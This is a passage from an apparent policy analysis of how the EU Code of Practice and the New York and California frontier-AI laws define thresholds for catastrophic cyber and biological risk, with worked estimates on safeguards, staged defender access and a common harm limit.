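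Every developer's list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the wording reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the weapons and cyber entries both cover significantly lower barriers for attackers and significantly greater impact. However, the weapons entry covers attacks and accidents in general, while the cyber entry is about "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Ordinary invoice fraud therefore seems to fall outside the cyber entry, however much AI increases such fraud.

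The Code thus applies one procedure to both domains and lets developers set the numbers. But it also requires them to judge overall risk, which gives them a reason to use a common measure, because they cannot sensibly add a "moderate" cyber risk to a "high" biological one.

Two American states do use numerical thresholds to define catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 contains the same definition. New York's governor signed the amended text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York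 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The law applies the same figures to both domains, but its conditions mean that it covers a much smaller share of misuse by people in cyber than in biology. Expert-level assistance from a model is enough for weapons, whereas in cyber the model must carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal used a chatbot's advice to write a worm that did $10 billion in damage, the cyber clause would apparently not apply, although similar help with a biological weapon would count. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign might also have fallen outside the clause, whatever its cost, because people directed the AI and controlled the final theft.

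The single-incident rule excludes more losses. A thousand unrelated intrusions of $1 million each would never qualify, while a worm that hit a thousand firms might, if a court treated it as one incident. New York's act also excludes falls in share prices, and its definition of property doesn't explicitly include business lost during an outage, which can be a large part of the cost.

The act sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. The exclusion applies only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the general kind of AI model that the law covers. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same answer.

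These rules do not cap the risk. New York requires large developers to set and publish their own thresholds and follow their own rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $1 billion figure determines which risks they must address, but the act sets no maximum probability for those risks. The act also puts 51 deaths and a million deaths in the same category, although *California SB 53* (2025) calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

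| Standard | Number | Maximum frequency | Same number for cyber and biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Each developer sets its own tiers | Each developer decides | No common number |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | None | Yes, but with different conditions |
| US limit on reactor core damage | One damaged core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | Not applicable |

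The nuclear limit is the most useful precedent because it pairs an event with a maximum frequency. Core damage is an intermediate step, since the plant's outer barriers may still protect the public. A similar step in cyber might be a criminal group obtaining a working exploit for very widely used software. In biology it might be a novice producing a dangerous virus. Regulators could derive a limit for each from a single limit on disasters:

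allowed chance of the step = allowed chance of a disaster ÷ chance that the step leads to one

Suppose regulators allow a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster in each domain. If 5% of exploits of a certain kind lead to disaster, the yearly limit for that kind of exploit is 1 in 50. If 20% of viruses of a certain kind lead to disaster, the yearly limit for that kind of virus is 1 in 200. The same standard for harm can therefore produce different working limits, each for something that specialists in the field can study.

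However, AI has no obvious counterpart to the reactor-year or to the flight hour in aviation's limit. If regulators set a limit for each AI model, the total risk would grow with the number of models. Twenty models that each added an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster would together add about 1 in 500. If all twenty helped the same few attackers, the total would be lower, because each attacker needs only one model.

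### Safeguards as a factor in the estimate

To include safeguards in a model like SaferAI's, an analyst can multiply the harm that each group of attackers would add by the chance that the group obtains the capability:

added annual harm = sum over all groups of (chance of obtaining the capability × harm added if they do)

Murray and colleagues mention a framework by Barrett and others that combines evidence about threats and safeguards into one such estimate. The chance of obtaining the capability itself has several parts, since an attacker can get past a model's refusals, use a stolen account, steal the model or download a similar one. If these routes are independent,

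chance of obtaining it = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

where each r is the chance that one route works. With invented values of 20% for getting past refusals, 5% for a stolen account and 2% for theft of the model, the result is about 26%. Now suppose someone releases an equally capable open-weight model that 90% of attackers can run. The result jumps to 93%, and even perfect refusals on the original model would only bring it down to 91%.

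The EU Code accounts for a version of this problem by exempting a model from its security rules against theft if people can already download a more capable one.

Safeguards also work better against some attackers than others. Under the Code, developers should protect their models at least against groups of about ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million for the operation, roughly OC3 on RAND's scale. A state at OC4 or OC5 might still be able to steal the model. Such theft matters more for sabotage of infrastructure, where states are among the main suspects, than for a biological threshold that concerns novices. But states already have skilled staff, so the model's capability may add less to what they can do.

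The average can also hide how much harm one successful group could enable. If 200 criminal groups each have an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, only two succeed on average, which looks like a 99% reduction. But if one of them finds an exploit for widely used software and sells or leaks it, the others no longer need the model. Safeguards could then prevent most ordinary misuse but do little to reduce the risk of extreme harm.

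Written instructions for making a virus can leak too, but anyone who receives them still needs a laboratory, materials and practice. This allows a second check outside the AI company, such as screening DNA orders. If a model's safeguards let 20% of would-be attackers through and DNA screening lets 25% through, only 5% get past both. The share would be higher if the people who can fool one check are also better at fooling the other. The FRI's panel expected safeguards and DNA screening together to remove most of the added biological risk.

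All of these probabilities need to be measured, and they change over time. The Code's appendix on testing calls for developers to assess how well their safeguards work, to what extent people have already bypassed them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

### Why defenders get access first

Refusing cyber requests can block defenders as well as attackers, because both may send exactly the same request for the model to find a flaw and show that it is real. They differ only in what they do afterwards. Staged access lets a developer distinguish them by who they are instead of what they ask. The Code lists it among possible safeguards, with vetted users getting access first and others later, as monitoring shows how people use the model. OpenAI took this approach when it limited Astra's advanced cyber work to a small group.

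The aim is to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose defenders with early access find a set of serious flaws, and organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The second column assumes that 10% of systems never get an update:

| Head start | Still vulnerable if all can be fixed | Still vulnerable if 10% never are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 50% | 55% |
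| 3 months | 12.5% | 21% |
| 6 months | 1.6% | 11% |

A delay of a few months can remove most of the danger, but further delay does little to protect equipment that nobody updates, which may include the controls of power stations and factories. The head start also ends when a comparable open-weight model appears. In AISI's recent comparisons, open-weight models generally lagged by roughly four to seven months.

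Giving the makers of widely used software access to the capability first provides the most protection for the least risk of a leak. A software maker that fixes its own product protects every customer who installs the update, while a bank that searches its own network for flaws mainly protects itself. Each additional user also creates another way for the capability to leak.

The estimate should also include defenders' gains. Suppose a model adds $3 billion a year in losses from attacks but helps defenders prevent $4 billion. A limit of $1 billion a year on the harm attackers cause would block the model, even though total losses would fall by $1 billion. A limit on net harm would allow it, even if large banks accounted for most of the savings and small hospitals suffered most of the new attacks.

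In biology, staged access mainly lets useful research continue. The Code encourages protections that don't unduly reduce a model's value to medicine, and vetted laboratories could keep access to abilities that the public can't use. But six months of early access wouldn't usually remove the danger, because a vaccine against one virus may be useless against another, so the case for giving defenders a head start is much stronger in cyber.

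### Whether to use one limit

The main reason for a common standard is that it reveals inconsistent choices. With separate limits for money and deaths, a developer could be strict where safeguards cost little and lenient where they would drive away customers. Separate limits also don't help a developer choose between spending $100 million to prevent $150 million in fraud and spending it to prevent 100 expected deaths. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that AI systems could be sorted into tiers by expected harm, with specific safeguards for each tier. It argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

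A common standard needs an exchange rate between money and lives, and critics may reasonably object to that. The state laws imply one. If $1 billion in damage is treated as equivalent to 50 deaths or serious injuries, each death or serious injury counts as $20 million. The New York State Senate's original version of the state's act used $1 billion and 100 people, or $10 million each, so legislators probably didn't intend to set either value.

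At $20 million per death, Righetti's central estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year from AI-assisted bioterrorism comes to $240 billion. That is more than three times the $67 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues' guesses imply for public access to a strong cyber model. But Righetti's range for total deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or $24 billion to $6.1 trillion, so this comparison isn't a reliable way to tell which risk is larger. Setting separate limits for cyber and biological risk also implies an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, but makes it harder to notice.

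A common limit can allow for differences in uncertainty, which might otherwise favour separate limits, by requiring developers to be equally confident of staying below it in both domains. Analysts can check estimates of ordinary cybercrime against new losses every year, but they can't do that for epidemics. Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI is 1%, with an upper end of 13%. If the limit were 1% and developers had to be 95% confident of staying below it, an estimate with the same relative uncertainty would need a central value no higher than about 0.08%. The central estimate for a better-measured cyber risk could be much closer to the limit. The drawback is that a developer might fail to meet the standard because of uncertainty about terrorists' intentions, which no test of its model could reduce.

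A common limit on severe events seems right for cyber and biological misuse. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be specific to their context. That is a good argument for different tests, safeguards and access rules, but it doesn't show that a billion-dollar disaster is more acceptable when software causes it than when a biological virus does. Ordinary cybercrime also needs a limit on average losses, because it can do enormous total damage without any single severe event.

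A single cut-off at $1 billion would still treat a moderate disaster and a global one alike. A sliding limit would avoid this:

allowed yearly chance = c ÷ (size of the loss)^k

If k is 1 and the allowed chance of a loss of at least $1 billion is 1 in 100, the allowed chance is 1 in 1,000 for $10 billion and 1 in 100,000 for $1 trillion. A higher k would be stricter about the largest losses. Wisakanto and colleagues' semi-quantitative method, which Murray and colleagues describe, is a rougher version of the same idea. Its ten levels combine likelihood bands with severities from marginal to globally catastrophic, so an analyst could use it to rate both cyber and biological risks without claiming much precision.

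Any such limit would have to apply to the risk that AI adds. NotPetya happened without AI, and one $10 billion worm in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 suggests a baseline of very roughly 6% a year. That is about 60 times the 1 in 1,000 in this example, so every model would fail a limit on total risk, even a model that made such worms less likely.
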